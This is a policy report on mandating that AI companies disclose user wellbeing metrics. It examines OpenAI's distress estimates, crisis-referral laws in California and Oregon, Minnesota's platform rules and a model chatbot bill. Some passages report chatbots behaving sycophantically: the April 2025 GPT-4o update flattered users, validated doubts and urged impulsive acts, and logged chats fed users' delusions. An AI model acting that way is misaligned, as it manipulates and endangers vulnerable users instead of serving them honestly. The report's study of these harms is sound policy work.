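# Requiring AI Companies to Publish User Wellbeing Metrics: Arguments, Evidence and Likely Effects

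## What wellbeing metrics are and what AI companies now disclose

A user wellbeing metric is a figure about how the people who use a product are faring, such as how many show signs of distress or rely on it in a way that crowds out the rest of their lives. AI companies rarely announce such figures, though they often announce user counts. In early December 2026, OpenAI said its chatbot ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. OpenAI's one large disclosure about users' mental state dates from October 2025, when ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users. The policy question is whether the law should include a disclosure mandate, which would require AI companies to report how users are faring as well as how many there are.

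Engagement metrics measure use, such as weekly users, minutes spent, messages sent and the share of people who come back. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* reports that people send roughly 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up, and attributes the rise to growing confidence in the technology. That may well be right, but the count would also rise if some of those people had started bringing to ChatGPT the troubles they used to bring to friends. Even the simplest count is imprecise. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users*, OpenAI acknowledges in its own research that one person with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once.

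Wellbeing metrics can draw on what people write in their chats, how they behave (such as having long sessions at four in the morning), or what they say when asked how they are. One example is the share of weekly users whose messages suggest psychosis or mania. A dependence indicator is a wellbeing metric that tracks reliance on a chatbot that displaces time with people, sleep, work or other parts of life. Companies also call this "emotional reliance", and one indicator of it is the share of weekly users who seem unusually attached to ChatGPT. Hours of use alone would not qualify, since someone who spends six hours a day with a chatbot may be using it to write a dissertation.

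### OpenAI's figures of October 2025

On 27 October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) mostly concerns the model's replies, but it also estimates how many users show signs of three kinds of trouble in a given week.

| Sign in users' conversations | Share of weekly users | People, at 800 million weekly users | Share of messages |
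|---|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts) |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The head counts come from Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, not from OpenAI. Multiplying 800 million by 0.0007 gives 560,000, and multiplying it by 0.0015 gives 1.2 million.

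These figures are prevalence estimates, which estimate the share of users or messages that show a given sign in a given period, such as a week. To make one, a company defines the sign, uses a program called a classifier to flag conversations that fit the definition, and divides the number of people with a flagged conversation by the number of people active in that period. OpenAI warned that because these signs are so rare, small differences in method can change the result considerably.

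The three shares cannot be added to get a total, because some users show more than one sign. The combined figure must lie between 0.15% of weekly users (1.2 million people), if the groups overlap as much as they can, and 0.37% (about 3 million), if they do not overlap. The yearly total is also unknown, because it depends on how many of the same people are in trouble from week to week. With a stable user base, a weekly share of 0.15% could mean anything from 0.15% of users a year, if they are the same people every week, to 7.8%, if they are different people in each of the 52 weeks. The true figure is presumably in between, and a small group in lasting trouble would need different help from a large group passing through a bad week.

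The shares also don't measure harm that ChatGPT has done. Many people were in distress before chatbots existed. Platformer cites an estimate from the National Alliance on Mental Illness that about one in eight Americans between 18 and 25 seriously considered suicide during 2024. Some of the 1.2 million will have come to ChatGPT with a crisis that began elsewhere, and the conversation may have helped some of them.

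OpenAI gave only one reading for each sign, so nobody outside the company could tell whether the shares were rising or falling. It gave no error range. It did not split the figures by age, or by how long people had used ChatGPT, which is one of the first places to look for dependence. It also reported no outside check of the shares. More than 170 clinicians worked with the company, but they wrote ideal answers, rated the model's replies and advised on the approach, while OpenAI did the counting itself.

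In its headline result, OpenAI estimated that replies falling short of its standards had become 65% to 80% less common, but it did not say how common they had been before. A 65% cut could mean the failure rate fell from 30% of sensitive conversations to about 10%, or from 1% to 0.35%.

Steven Adler, who led safety work at OpenAI until late 2024, had warned that AI companies tend to publish what reflects well on them. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu quotes the warning and observes that the subtitle of OpenAI's post advertises the improvement. Adler is partly right, but a company that wanted only good press would hardly have volunteered a percentage that any journalist could convert into 1.2 million people. The greater weakness of voluntary disclosure here is that nothing obliged OpenAI to publish such figures again.

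### What OpenAI has published since

Platformer hoped for updated figures in six months or a year. That year ended in October 2026, and OpenAI does not appear to have published the three user shares again. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), from February, says that 900 million people use ChatGPT each week and covers parental controls, new evaluation methods and lawsuits, but it gives no new figure on distress or reliance. If the 2025 shares still held at 1.2 billion weekly users, 840,000 people would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.8 million would fall into each of the other two groups. There is no particular reason to assume the shares still hold, since OpenAI has replaced the model several times and the user base has grown by half.

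OpenAI does regularly publish test scores in system cards, the safety documents it releases with new models. Staff assemble a set of difficult conversations, the model replies, and a second AI model marks each reply against company policy. The score is the share of replies that pass. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, published alongside the October post, introduced such tests for mental health and emotional reliance. On the mental health test, 92% of the updated model's replies passed, compared with 27% for the previous version.

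A model's test score does not measure how common a problem is among its users. The score could reach 100% while the number of dependent users doubled, because more people might start using the model, or use it for longer, for reasons unrelated to its replies in the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (August 2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) both caution that error rates on these tests do not represent ordinary traffic, because staff built the tests around cases that existing models handled badly.

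The August card also shows how far test results can diverge from live use. In simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of acceptable replies fell from 96.7% with the previous model to 90.1% with the new one, so the share of bad replies tripled. In trials with real users, however, OpenAI observed no such increase, and it said it would look into the disparity. A reader given only one of these results would have either concluded that ChatGPT had become markedly more dangerous for suicidal users or seen no sign of a problem.

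Measuring replies in live use is useful, and OpenAI has published a little of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports a test in which the company tried the new models on a limited number of users and compared how often they gave undesired replies. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.1 Instant seemed to do worse than the October model, with low statistical confidence, while GPT-5.1 Thinking did better than its predecessor, with high confidence. OpenAI gave the direction of each change but no rates. The test again measured what ChatGPT writes, so it doesn't show how many people are attached to it. Nor does the benchmark in OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), a public set of realistic mental health conversations that the company developed with more than 80 licensed experts.

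OpenAI's figures on teenagers are the closest thing to a second disclosure. In October 2026 the company reported that teens spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). It also said that nearly half of the teens who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the chat within five minutes (凤凰网科技, *OpenAI首份青少年报告*, 2026). All of these are engagement metrics, although OpenAI presented the last as a sign that its efforts to encourage sensible use are working. The average could be low even if a small group of teens used ChatGPT for much of the night. The effect of the reminder can't be judged without a comparison with teens who didn't see one, since many chats end within five minutes anyway.

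On the same day, the nonprofit Common Sense Media published the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which rates the product an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts with a linked parent, and no alert arrived. OpenAI replied that a link can take hours to become active and that most of the testing had probably finished by then. Common Sense Media answered that it had left some of the accounts linked for long enough, as 凤凰网科技 reported. Outsiders can settle such a dispute by repeating the test, but only OpenAI has the conversations that would show how many real teenagers needed an alert.

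### Google, Meta, Anthropic and Character.AI

The figures available for OpenAI's competitors are also mostly user counts. *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) cites Google's claim that its chatbot Gemini has over 750 million active users, and outside estimates of 18 to 30 million for Anthropic's Claude.

Some companies have shared more with researchers than with the public. Anthropic and OpenAI gave Transluce, a research group that tests AI systems, anonymized information about how real people talk to Claude and ChatGPT about mental health, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more lifelike. Those two companies and Google DeepMind also gave it special access to study how the consumer apps differ from the versions that most testers use. Transluce then ran over 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model variants, including some from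 Meta. It found that newer models respond much better to people in obvious crisis but still sometimes struggle when suicide comes up in creative writing or roleplay.

Tests with simulated users allow comparisons between companies, but only of how their models behave. They cannot measure the share of real users in distress on Gemini, Claude, Meta's assistant or Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, so they provide no figure to compare with OpenAI's 0.15%. The four companies may still publish other information about wellbeing. But there is no agreed definition of healthy use, so a figure from Anthropic and one from Meta might not measure the same thing.

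### Kinds of mandate

A legislature that wanted more than companies volunteer would have to decide who receives the information. A company can publish its figures or give them to a regulator in confidence. A confidential report can go into more detail, such as shares by age group or among the heaviest users, with less danger that someone misreads a small number or works out who is behind it. The price is that journalists, researchers and rival companies cannot check it. (California's companion chatbot law, for one, has reports go to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.)

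Companies can disclose numbers, such as OpenAI's 0.15%, or narrative reports that set out which risks they see and what they do about them. The yearly risk assessments under the EU's Digital Services Act, which covers very large online platforms and search engines, are closer to narrative reports. Numbers allow comparison over time if the definition stays the same, but OpenAI has cautioned that its future measurements may not be comparable with past ones. A narrative can explain a number, but it can also make it harder to notice.

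Companies can also be required to report periodically or after particular incidents. Quarterly figures show trends, while incident reports describe particular events, such as a suicide after months of conversation, in detail that a percentage can't convey. But incident reports can't be used to estimate prevalence, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. The Human Line Project, a Canadian organization that collects chat logs from people who have been through delusional episodes with chatbots, already has this problem. Mills Rodrigo reports that it holds almost 450 stories, all from people who chose to come forward.

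A law could combine these choices in any way. For example, it could require companies to publish a number every quarter, submit a confidential breakdown by age once a year, and report any death within days.

### How disclosure might act

This information helps users only if someone acts on it. Users or their parents might choose a different chatbot, but they would first have to look at the figures and be able to compare them across products.

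Investors and the press might pressure a company whose numbers look bad. Mills Rodrigo credits alarming headlines and lawsuits with pushing companies to update their models. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, the company said it would make ChatGPT better at recognizing distress. Its response to one family's story is at best indirect evidence that a company would respond the same way to a published percentage.

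Published metrics would give regulators and courts evidence. A California court has already combined a number of mental health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding. Eric Lin, a Stanford psychiatrist who testified for Washington State's chatbot disclosure law, told Mills Rodrigo that he wanted more data from the big model companies "so that we could make more informed decisions."

The last route is through the company's own managers. If a company must report a figure every quarter, someone there has to produce it, and managers may begin to watch it as they watch growth. OpenAI offers a small example, although no law was involved. In October 2025 it added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models. Two weeks later those tests showed a slight decline in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI said it was investigating but still released the model.

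## What laws and bills already require

US states have begun to require some disclosure, but mostly about things other than user wellbeing. Companion chatbot laws in California, Oregon and Washington require companies to report how many crisis referrals their chatbots make. These are messages that direct someone who mentions suicide or self-harm to a helpline. Minnesota's social media law requires detailed disclosure about use. A model bill from three advocacy groups and draft rules from China address user dependence.

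### Crisis referrals in California, Oregon and Washington

California's SB 243 became law in October 2025. The final text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires anyone who offers a companion chatbot in the state to report to the Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. The report must give the number of referral notices the operator issued in the previous calendar year, so the first reports should cover 2026. It must also cover the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts, and for preventing chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or actions. The office must post the data on its website, so the public will see the number of notices.

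Nothing else may go into the report. An operator that wanted to disclose how many users it has, or how many are teenagers, would have to publish those figures elsewhere. The act also requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation," but the report cannot include the results.

It isn't clear how many products the act covers. The act defines a companion chatbot as one that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by keeping up a relationship over several conversations. Replika and Character.AI, which market their chatbots as companions, clearly fit. TechNet, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, argued that the definition also covers general-purpose models, and asked whether a chatbot running a mock job interview would be meeting a social need. If TechNet is right, OpenAI will have to report on ChatGPT too.

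The July 2025 draft of the bill was considerably broader than the final act. The Assembly Committee on Judiciary's analysis of that draft, *Companion Chatbots* (2025), lists two counts that are missing from the act: the number of user interactions in which the operator detected suicidal thoughts, and the number of times the chatbot itself brought the subject up. Independent auditors would have checked compliance regularly, and operators would have had to post a summary of the results. Operators would also have had to take reasonable steps to stop their chatbots from encouraging more use.

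The committee's staff warned that counting what users express could raise free speech problems, and noted that the bill's author was interested in narrowing the reporting duty. That probably explains why the final act requires companies to count something they send instead of something users say. It doesn't fully explain why the second count, arguably the more useful of the two, was dropped. When a chatbot raises suicide unprompted, the product is probably at fault, whatever state the user is in, and a company could reasonably aim for zero such cases.

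Amendments made on 4 September 2025 replaced the audits with self-reporting, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group that had backed the bill, then withdrew its support. In its letter, the group objected to weaker protections for minors, exemptions for video games and smart speakers, the removal of the audits, and the wait until July 2027 for the first reports. It called what remained "little more than value signaling." Its four objections did not include the narrower counts. *Senate Third Reading* lists no other group that withdrew its support.

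The state is unlikely to check the numbers closely. According to the same analysis, the public health department expected to collect and publish them with its existing staff. People injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, but someone harmed by a chatbot will seldom be able to tell that a yearly total was wrong.

Oregon's *Senate Bill 1546*, which both chambers passed in March 2026, requires operators to post a report on a public website by 31 December each year, rather than submit it to a state office. The report must include the number of referrals in the preceding calendar year and the details of the operator's protocol. A report posted at the December 2028 deadline would cover 2027, so some of its data would be almost two years old. Washington's HB 2225 also requires operators to post a similar report on a public website.

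Oregon's act may cover fewer products than California's. It defines an "artificial intelligence companion" as a product designed to simulate a lasting relationship by remembering past conversations, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. A product must meet all three conditions, so a general assistant that waits for the user to speak first may fall outside the act, no matter how attached its users become.

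The protocol requirement is stricter than the reporting requirement. An Oregon operator must use clinical best practices to decide what the chatbot does when someone keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. The report doesn't separate these cases, where the helpline message alone wasn't enough, from the rest. Ten referrals that one person ignores therefore add as much to the total as ten referrals that each lead a different person to call the helpline.

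### Why a referral count is not a wellbeing metric

Suppose a companion app has 5 million users, who in one year write 20,000 messages that ought to trigger a referral. The app's classifier catches half of them, and the company reports 10,000 referrals. The next year it reports 20,000. There are at least four explanations:

- The app has twice as many users, who are no more distressed than before.
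- The app has the same number of users, and they write about suicide twice as often.
- Nothing about the users has changed, but the classifier now catches all 20,000 messages.
- The company has made the trigger more sensitive, and the extra 10,000 referrals went to novelists, nursing students and people quoting song lyrics.

The reported number is the same under the second explanation, which is bad news, and the third, which is good news. A fall in the count is equally hard to interpret. A drop to 5,000 could mean that fewer people are in crisis or that the classifier is missing three-quarters of the messages it should catch.

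The count also measures notices rather than people, so one user could add fifty to the total in a month. The California and Oregon acts do not specify whether a company should count referrals to everyone or only to people in the state. Two companies could therefore follow the same act and report totals that differ many times over.

Differences in referral counts between companies would mostly reflect size. In October 2025, OpenAI's estimates implied that about 1.2 million people a week showed explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. If each of them received one referral that week, and the weekly number held steady, ChatGPT would issue about 62 million referrals a year. A small app with a reckless chatbot might issue 3,000, so ranking the two by referral count would make the small app look safer for suicidal teenagers.

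The count would be much more informative alongside three other figures that neither California nor Oregon requires: the number of different people who received a referral, the number of active users, and the share of genuine cases that the classifier catches. Dividing the first figure by the second would give an estimate of prevalence, and the third would show how far to trust that estimate. To measure the third, clinicians would have to read a random sample of conversations, including some that the classifier had not flagged.

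The referral count mainly describes what the company's safety system did and shows very little about how users are doing. It still helps check that a protocol exists. An app with millions of users and no referrals almost certainly has a broken protocol, and a sudden jump in referrals would give a regulator a reason to ask what happened.

### Minnesota's statistics on use

Minnesota's law is much more detailed, but it applies to social media, not chatbots. The Minnesota Legislature passed the *Prohibiting Social Media Manipulation Act* (2024) with an effective date of 1 July 2025. It covers platforms with more than 10,000 monthly active account holders in the state (Minnesota Legislature, *Scope; Exclusions*).

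The Minnesota Legislature's *Transparency Requirements for Social Media Platforms* (2025), section 325M.33, requires platforms to publish statistics on how active their account holders are. For each kind of activity, including messaging, commenting, posting and time spent, a platform must publish the amount at the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th, 90th, 95th, 99th and 99.9th percentiles of account holders.

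The highest percentiles are the most valuable because they show how much time the heaviest users spend. One account in a thousand exceeds the 99.9th percentile, which is 10,000 accounts on a platform with 10 million. A platform might have a median of 12 minutes a day and a 99.9th percentile of 11 hours, and readers couldn't learn the second figure from the median alone. OpenAI's average for teenagers' use of ChatGPT also leaves out the heaviest use, which a table of percentiles would show.

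The percentiles cover "all platform account holders," including those with dormant accounts. If more than half of a platform's accounts are dormant, its median time spent is zero. Dormant accounts also lower the upper percentiles, so usage will appear lower on a platform that never deletes old accounts than on one that does.

Platforms must also report how many notifications they send at each of the eight percentiles, split into those they consider time-sensitive and those they don't, for the whole day and for each hour between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The night hours come to 128 figures (eight hours, eight percentiles and two kinds of notification). The figures would show how many notifications the most-notified accounts get at 3 a.m., but not whether those accounts belong to the people who spend 11 hours a day on the platform, since each set of percentiles ranks accounts separately.

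Finally, platforms must describe every product experiment on 1,000 or more users. Ravi Iyer, who helped design the law, wrote in The Boston Globe's *Surgeon General wants social media limits* (2024) that sharing internal data is particularly valuable. Experiments are probably the most valuable data because they can show how a design affects people, not just who uses it. But the results Minnesota requires cover how much users view or engage with content that they rate as high or low quality, that fits or doesn't fit their stated preferences, or that breaks the platform's rules. If a platform tested autoplay on 50,000 people and found that they slept less, it would have to describe the experiment, but the required results don't include the effect on sleep.

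Every figure in the section is therefore an engagement metric, or close to one. The section sets no schedule for updating the figures and does not provide for an auditor. A 2026 amendment, the Minnesota Legislature's *H.F.No. 4138*, keeps the existing duties and, from July 2027, also requires platforms to explain how they estimate users' ages.

It is unclear whether platforms have complied. NetChoice (2025), a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued on 30 June 2025, the day before the law took effect, partly on free speech grounds. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *‘Speech-police regime’* (2025) reported the next day that companies were due to start sharing the information and that the attorney general could act against any that didn't. Ten months later the judge had still not ruled, according to MPR News' *Tech industry sues to stop Minnesota’s social media health warning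 law* (2026).

### Minnesota's bill on yearlong comparisons

Another Minnesota bill, HF 3980, is meant to measure whether a platform's design benefits its users, which usage percentiles don't show. It relies on holdouts, groups of users whom a company keeps on an older version of its product to compare with everyone else. Legislators introduced the bill in the House on 5 March 2026 and sent it to the commerce committee, and track.mn's *HF3980* lists no action after that. The bill belongs to the 2025–2026 session, so supporters would have to reintroduce it in 2027.

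The Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4380* (2026), the companion bill in the Senate, would cover online platforms that use personal data to choose or rank what people see. A platform would have to exempt at least one group of users from design changes for 12 months or longer. Once a year, it would publish its measures of "long-term user value" for that group and for the rest of its users. An independent auditor, paid by the platform, would check the comparison and the disclosure every year.

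Long-term user value means outcomes that match a person's "deliberate and forward-looking preferences or aspirations." A platform would have to measure this value from what users tell it, such as survey answers, settings and ratings, or from predictions based on surveys. Clicks and viewing time would not count. The distinction is sensible because someone who watches videos until two in the morning may wish they had gone to bed.

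A platform could randomly choose 1% of its users in January to keep the old feed while it changes the feed for everyone else over the year. If 62% of the users with the old feed said in December that their time on the platform was well spent, and 58% of the others did, the changes to the feed would be the most likely reason for the gap, because random selection made the two groups alike at the start. OpenAI's prevalence estimates cannot support this kind of conclusion about cause.

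The bill leaves the rules for constructing the groups to the state's commerce commissioner and doesn't itself require that people be chosen at random. The scheme therefore depends on the commissioner getting the rules right. A holdout group of volunteers, for instance, would be nearly useless, because people who volunteer to keep an old design may be the ones who liked it best.

Small samples are another problem. The bill covers only users in Minnesota, so a platform with 100,000 users there would have a 1% holdout of 1,000 people. Even if everyone answered the survey, chance could move the group's result by about three percentage points in either direction, so a four-point gap would be barely distinguishable from chance. A larger holdout would reduce this error but keep more people on the old design.

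Each platform would also choose its own measures of long-term value. One might ask whether people feel closer to their friends, and another whether they found the videos they wanted. Readers could follow each platform over time but could not compare the two. Because each platform would be comparing a new design with its old one, it would also miss any harm that both designs cause. For example, a platform that had damaged its users' sleep to the same degree for ten years would report no difference.

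SF 4380 does not cover chatbots as such and would be awkward to apply to them. A company would have to keep an old model running for a year for the holdout, with any faults the new model corrected. The bill lets the commissioner exempt changes that reduce direct and immediate harm, but only if they don't also increase engagement or revenue. A new chatbot model usually changes many things at once, and one that responds better to people in distress may well be more popular too, which could rule out an exemption.

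### The People-First Chatbot Bill

The *People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) comes closest to requiring companies to disclose wellbeing metrics. It is a model bill, written for the Consumer Federation of America, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the children's advocacy group Fairplay, and it has no legal force unless a legislature adopts it. Dozens of organizations have endorsed it, including National Nurses United and Oxfam America. Its supporters want companies to be held responsible for chatbots as they would be for any other product that can injure people.

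The bill covers all chatbots, and not only companions. Providers would have to assess the risk of three things:

- Covered harms, meaning a user's death, suicide attempt, or psychiatric emergency that leads to urgent medical treatment.
- Emotional dependence, a pattern which indicates that someone "relies on a chatbot as a primary source of emotional support or social connection."
- Compulsive usage, meaning "persistent and repetitive use" that significantly affects a major life activity, such as sleeping, eating, socializing, learning or working.

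The attorney general would set the metrics for these assessments, and providers would have to publish information about the results at least every quarter. Common metrics would let readers compare companies. Readers could also see trends within a year if the definitions stayed the same.

A company can search its own records for signs of emotional dependence like those listed in the bill, such as a user calling the chatbot their main source of support or being distressed at the thought of losing it. An attorney general might turn these into a metric by using the share of monthly users who make such statements. This would be imperfect because the bill's definition would also cover people the chatbot may be helping, such as a widow who talks to it every evening because nobody else calls.

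Compulsive usage is harder to observe. The provider can see that someone was chatting at four in the morning, but not whether they had to be up for work or were on a night shift. It would probably have to ask a sample of users whether they had lost sleep, work or time with other people because of the chatbot. Covered harms are even harder to observe, because the provider may never learn of a suicide attempt unless the user mentions it later or the family sues.

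According to its summary, the bill would require companies to "publish key user safety metrics." The text requires them only to publish "information concerning the risk assessment" and lets the attorney general decide which categories of information that includes. The attorney general could demand the share of users who show signs of dependence, broken down by age, or could accept a few general paragraphs about the company's commitment to safety.

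No independent auditor would check the figures. The attorney general, district attorneys and municipalities could sue a provider for breaking the rules on assessment and publication. Users could sue over the bill's privacy and notice rules, but not over these.

The model bill restricts "emotional profiling," the use of chats or personal data to infer a user's emotional characteristics or vulnerabilities. A classifier for dependence might otherwise count as emotional profiling, so the definition excludes processing for user safety or to comply with the act. A company could still look for signs of dependence to report them, but it could not use chat logs to target advertising at users who showed them.

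### China's draft rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules for human-like AI services in December 2025. Under the draft, providers would have to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service, and intervene when they found extreme emotions or addiction. Once a service reached 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users, its provider would also have to carry out a safety assessment and send it to the regulator's provincial branch.

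The Chinese draft would require companies to look for dependence, which the American acts on crisis referrals do not. But it is meant more for intervening in individual cases than for producing public statistics, so companies would need to identify which users are in trouble, not just estimate how many are. The assessments would go to the government, and Chinese users might not learn what they contained.

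### The texts compared

The table runs roughly from the narrowest duty to the widest.

| Law or bill | Status | What companies report | Who sees it | How often | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Law since October 2025; reports start in July 2027 | Crisis referrals; protocols | Office of Suicide Prevention, which posts the data | Yearly | No independent auditor |
| Oregon SB 1546 (Washington's HB 2225 is similar) | Oregon's passed both chambers in March 2026 | Crisis referrals; protocol | The public | Yearly | No independent auditor in Oregon's act |
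| Minnesota 325M.33 (social media) | In effect since July 2025; no court ruling by late April 2026 | Use by percentile, time spent, notifications, product experiments | The public | No stated interval | No auditor; the attorney general can enforce |
| Minnesota HF 3980 and SF 4380 (platforms that rank content) | Introduced in March 2026; no later House action listed | Long-term user value, in holdouts and among other users | The public | Yearly | Independent auditor, every year |
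| People-First Chatbot Bill | Model bill, June 2026 | Risk of covered harms, emotional dependence and compulsive usage | The public | At least quarterly | No auditor; public authorities can sue |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Draft of December 2025 | Safety assessments | Provincial regulator | At set points, such as reaching 1 million registered users | The regulator |

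## The case for requiring publication

Those who want AI companies to publish more about their users' wellbeing include a former OpenAI safety lead, consumer and children's groups, academic researchers and dozens of attorneys general. Their arguments rest on different premises, so a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Only the companies have the data

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had mitigated ChatGPT's serious mental health issues and would soon allow erotica for verified adults. Steven Adler, OpenAI's former safety lead, doubted the mitigation claim and demanded "Prove it" in a New York Times essay, which Tangermann quotes in *Former OpenAI Insider Says It's Failed Its Users*.

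OpenAI published its estimates of users in distress the day before the essay appeared. Adler welcomed them as a first step but objected that they came without rates from earlier months, so nobody could tell whether anything had improved. In the version of the essay in DT Next's *Moral hazard*, he proposes regular reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter, and says laws may be necessary. He notes that YouTube, Meta and Reddit already publish such reports on other safety matters.

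Adler's argument rests on a moral premise, that a company which calls its product safe owes the public proof, and a factual one, that outsiders can't get the proof themselves. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much outsiders can learn. The researchers collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots, some found through the Human Line Project and others through a survey. Because there were so many messages, they used a language model to check them for 28 kinds of behavior. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive flattery or agreement, and 15.5% of the users' messages showed delusional thinking.

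The study shows a lot about how such conversations go, but it can't show how common they are, because the researchers looked for people who had been harmed. OpenAI, by contrast, could estimate the share of its weekly users who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania.

Lawmakers need to know how these cases begin as well as how many there are. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of its cases started with someone seeking therapy. If that is true generally, the laws in Illinois, Nevada and Tennessee that ban AI systems designed for mental health treatment will not cover most cases. But the figure could be too low, because people who went to a chatbot for therapy may be less willing to share their logs, and only the companies have the records needed to check.

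Adler also believes that companies already have the tools to measure this. He read the exchange of nearly a million words in which ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks that he had discovered a new kind of math. Wilkins reports in *Former OpenAI Researcher Horrified by Conversation Logs* that Adler concluded OpenAI's safety tools could easily have flagged the conversation. That is plausible, but we can't tell from one extreme case how many harmless conversations the same tools would flag.

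Kira Allmann, chief policy analyst at Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, argues in a report to the state legislature, *AI Chatbots* (2026), that a lack of public data delayed lawmakers' action on social media. Companies guarded their data, so researchers had to gather their own, slowly and often indirectly. Facts about the platforms came out gradually through whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits, and states only began passing laws specifically on social media in the last three years.

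This history is consistent with the claim that better data would have brought earlier laws, but doesn't establish it. JCOTS also points out that documented harm to individuals has been enough to change the rules for other unsafe products. If so, lawmakers could have acted on social media without population figures, and something besides missing data probably held them back.

### Companies manage what they are judged on

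Supporters of a mandate also expect reporting to change decisions inside companies. The best evidence that these decisions need to change comes from an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of what went wrong.

OpenAI trains its updates partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals rates them, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings probably made the problem worse, because users sometimes prefer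 agreeable answers.

Before the release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy, and its research on emotional reliance wasn't yet part of that process. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' doubts against the good results, and it chose to release the update.

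OpenAI finished rolling out the update on Friday 25 April. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a forum post, reproduces OpenAI's first statement, in which the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

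Adler estimates that a check for sycophancy costs less than $10 in computing power, so cost can't explain why OpenAI didn't have one. More likely, nobody there was accountable for the result. In a December 2025 letter to 13 AI companies, 42 attorneys general cited OpenAI's account. They asked the companies to keep revenue goals out of decisions about model safety, and to judge employees and leaders on safety outcomes, not only on growth or revenue.

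The GPT-4o episode is good evidence that a company can overlook what it doesn't measure, but weaker evidence for making companies publish wellbeing metrics. Without a disclosure mandate, OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promising that a model's bad behavior could block a launch.

A quarterly figure would also have been too slow. The update was fully live for only about four days, so even if it had doubled the share of users who seemed unusually attached to ChatGPT on those days, the average for a 91-day quarter would have risen by only about 4%. Publishing test results before a release, which the attorneys general also asked for, would work better for this kind of failure. But a company can publish results only for tests it runs, so a law would have had to require tests for sycophancy in advance.

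Older disclosure mandates provide some evidence on whether managers respond to a number because it is public.

### Voluntary disclosure is selective and can stop

Stephanie Nguyen, Erie Meyer and Samuel Levine, all former officials at federal consumer protection agencies, examined OpenAI's October 2025 figures in a brief for Georgetown Law (2025). They noted that OpenAI hadn't explained why it counted signs of psychosis and self-harm but not, for example, substance abuse, and that it hadn't committed to regular updates. They concluded that "single snapshots based on self-selected metrics" were not enough. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published the same figures again.

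Promises to publish haven't been very reliable either. Adler points out that xAI was late with its safety framework, and that Google DeepMind and OpenAI seem to have broken promises to release safety test results before major launches. He blames these failures on the pressure to compete.

Competition also gives companies a reason not to publish data on their users' wellbeing. OpenAI's estimates were soon used in arguments for regulating chatbots. Stanford's *Regulating AI Chatbots Used for Therapy and Emotional Support*, a policy brief by four researchers who study chatbots and mental health, cites OpenAI's estimate that more than a million users a week show suicidal intent. The brief has no equivalent figure for any competitor, whose users may be no better off. A mandate would remove this disadvantage of disclosure by making every company publish.

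The prediction that companies will mostly stay silent without a law can be tested, and there are already partial exceptions. OpenAI published its estimates. As Moore and colleagues note, Anthropic has estimated that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective," a category that covers emotional support, advice and companionship.

### Common definitions would allow comparison

However, Anthropic's 2.9% can't be compared with OpenAI's figures, because Anthropic counted conversations by topic, while OpenAI counted weekly users who showed signs of trouble. Someone who asks Claude every Sunday for advice about a difficult sister adds to Anthropic's figure but may be perfectly well.

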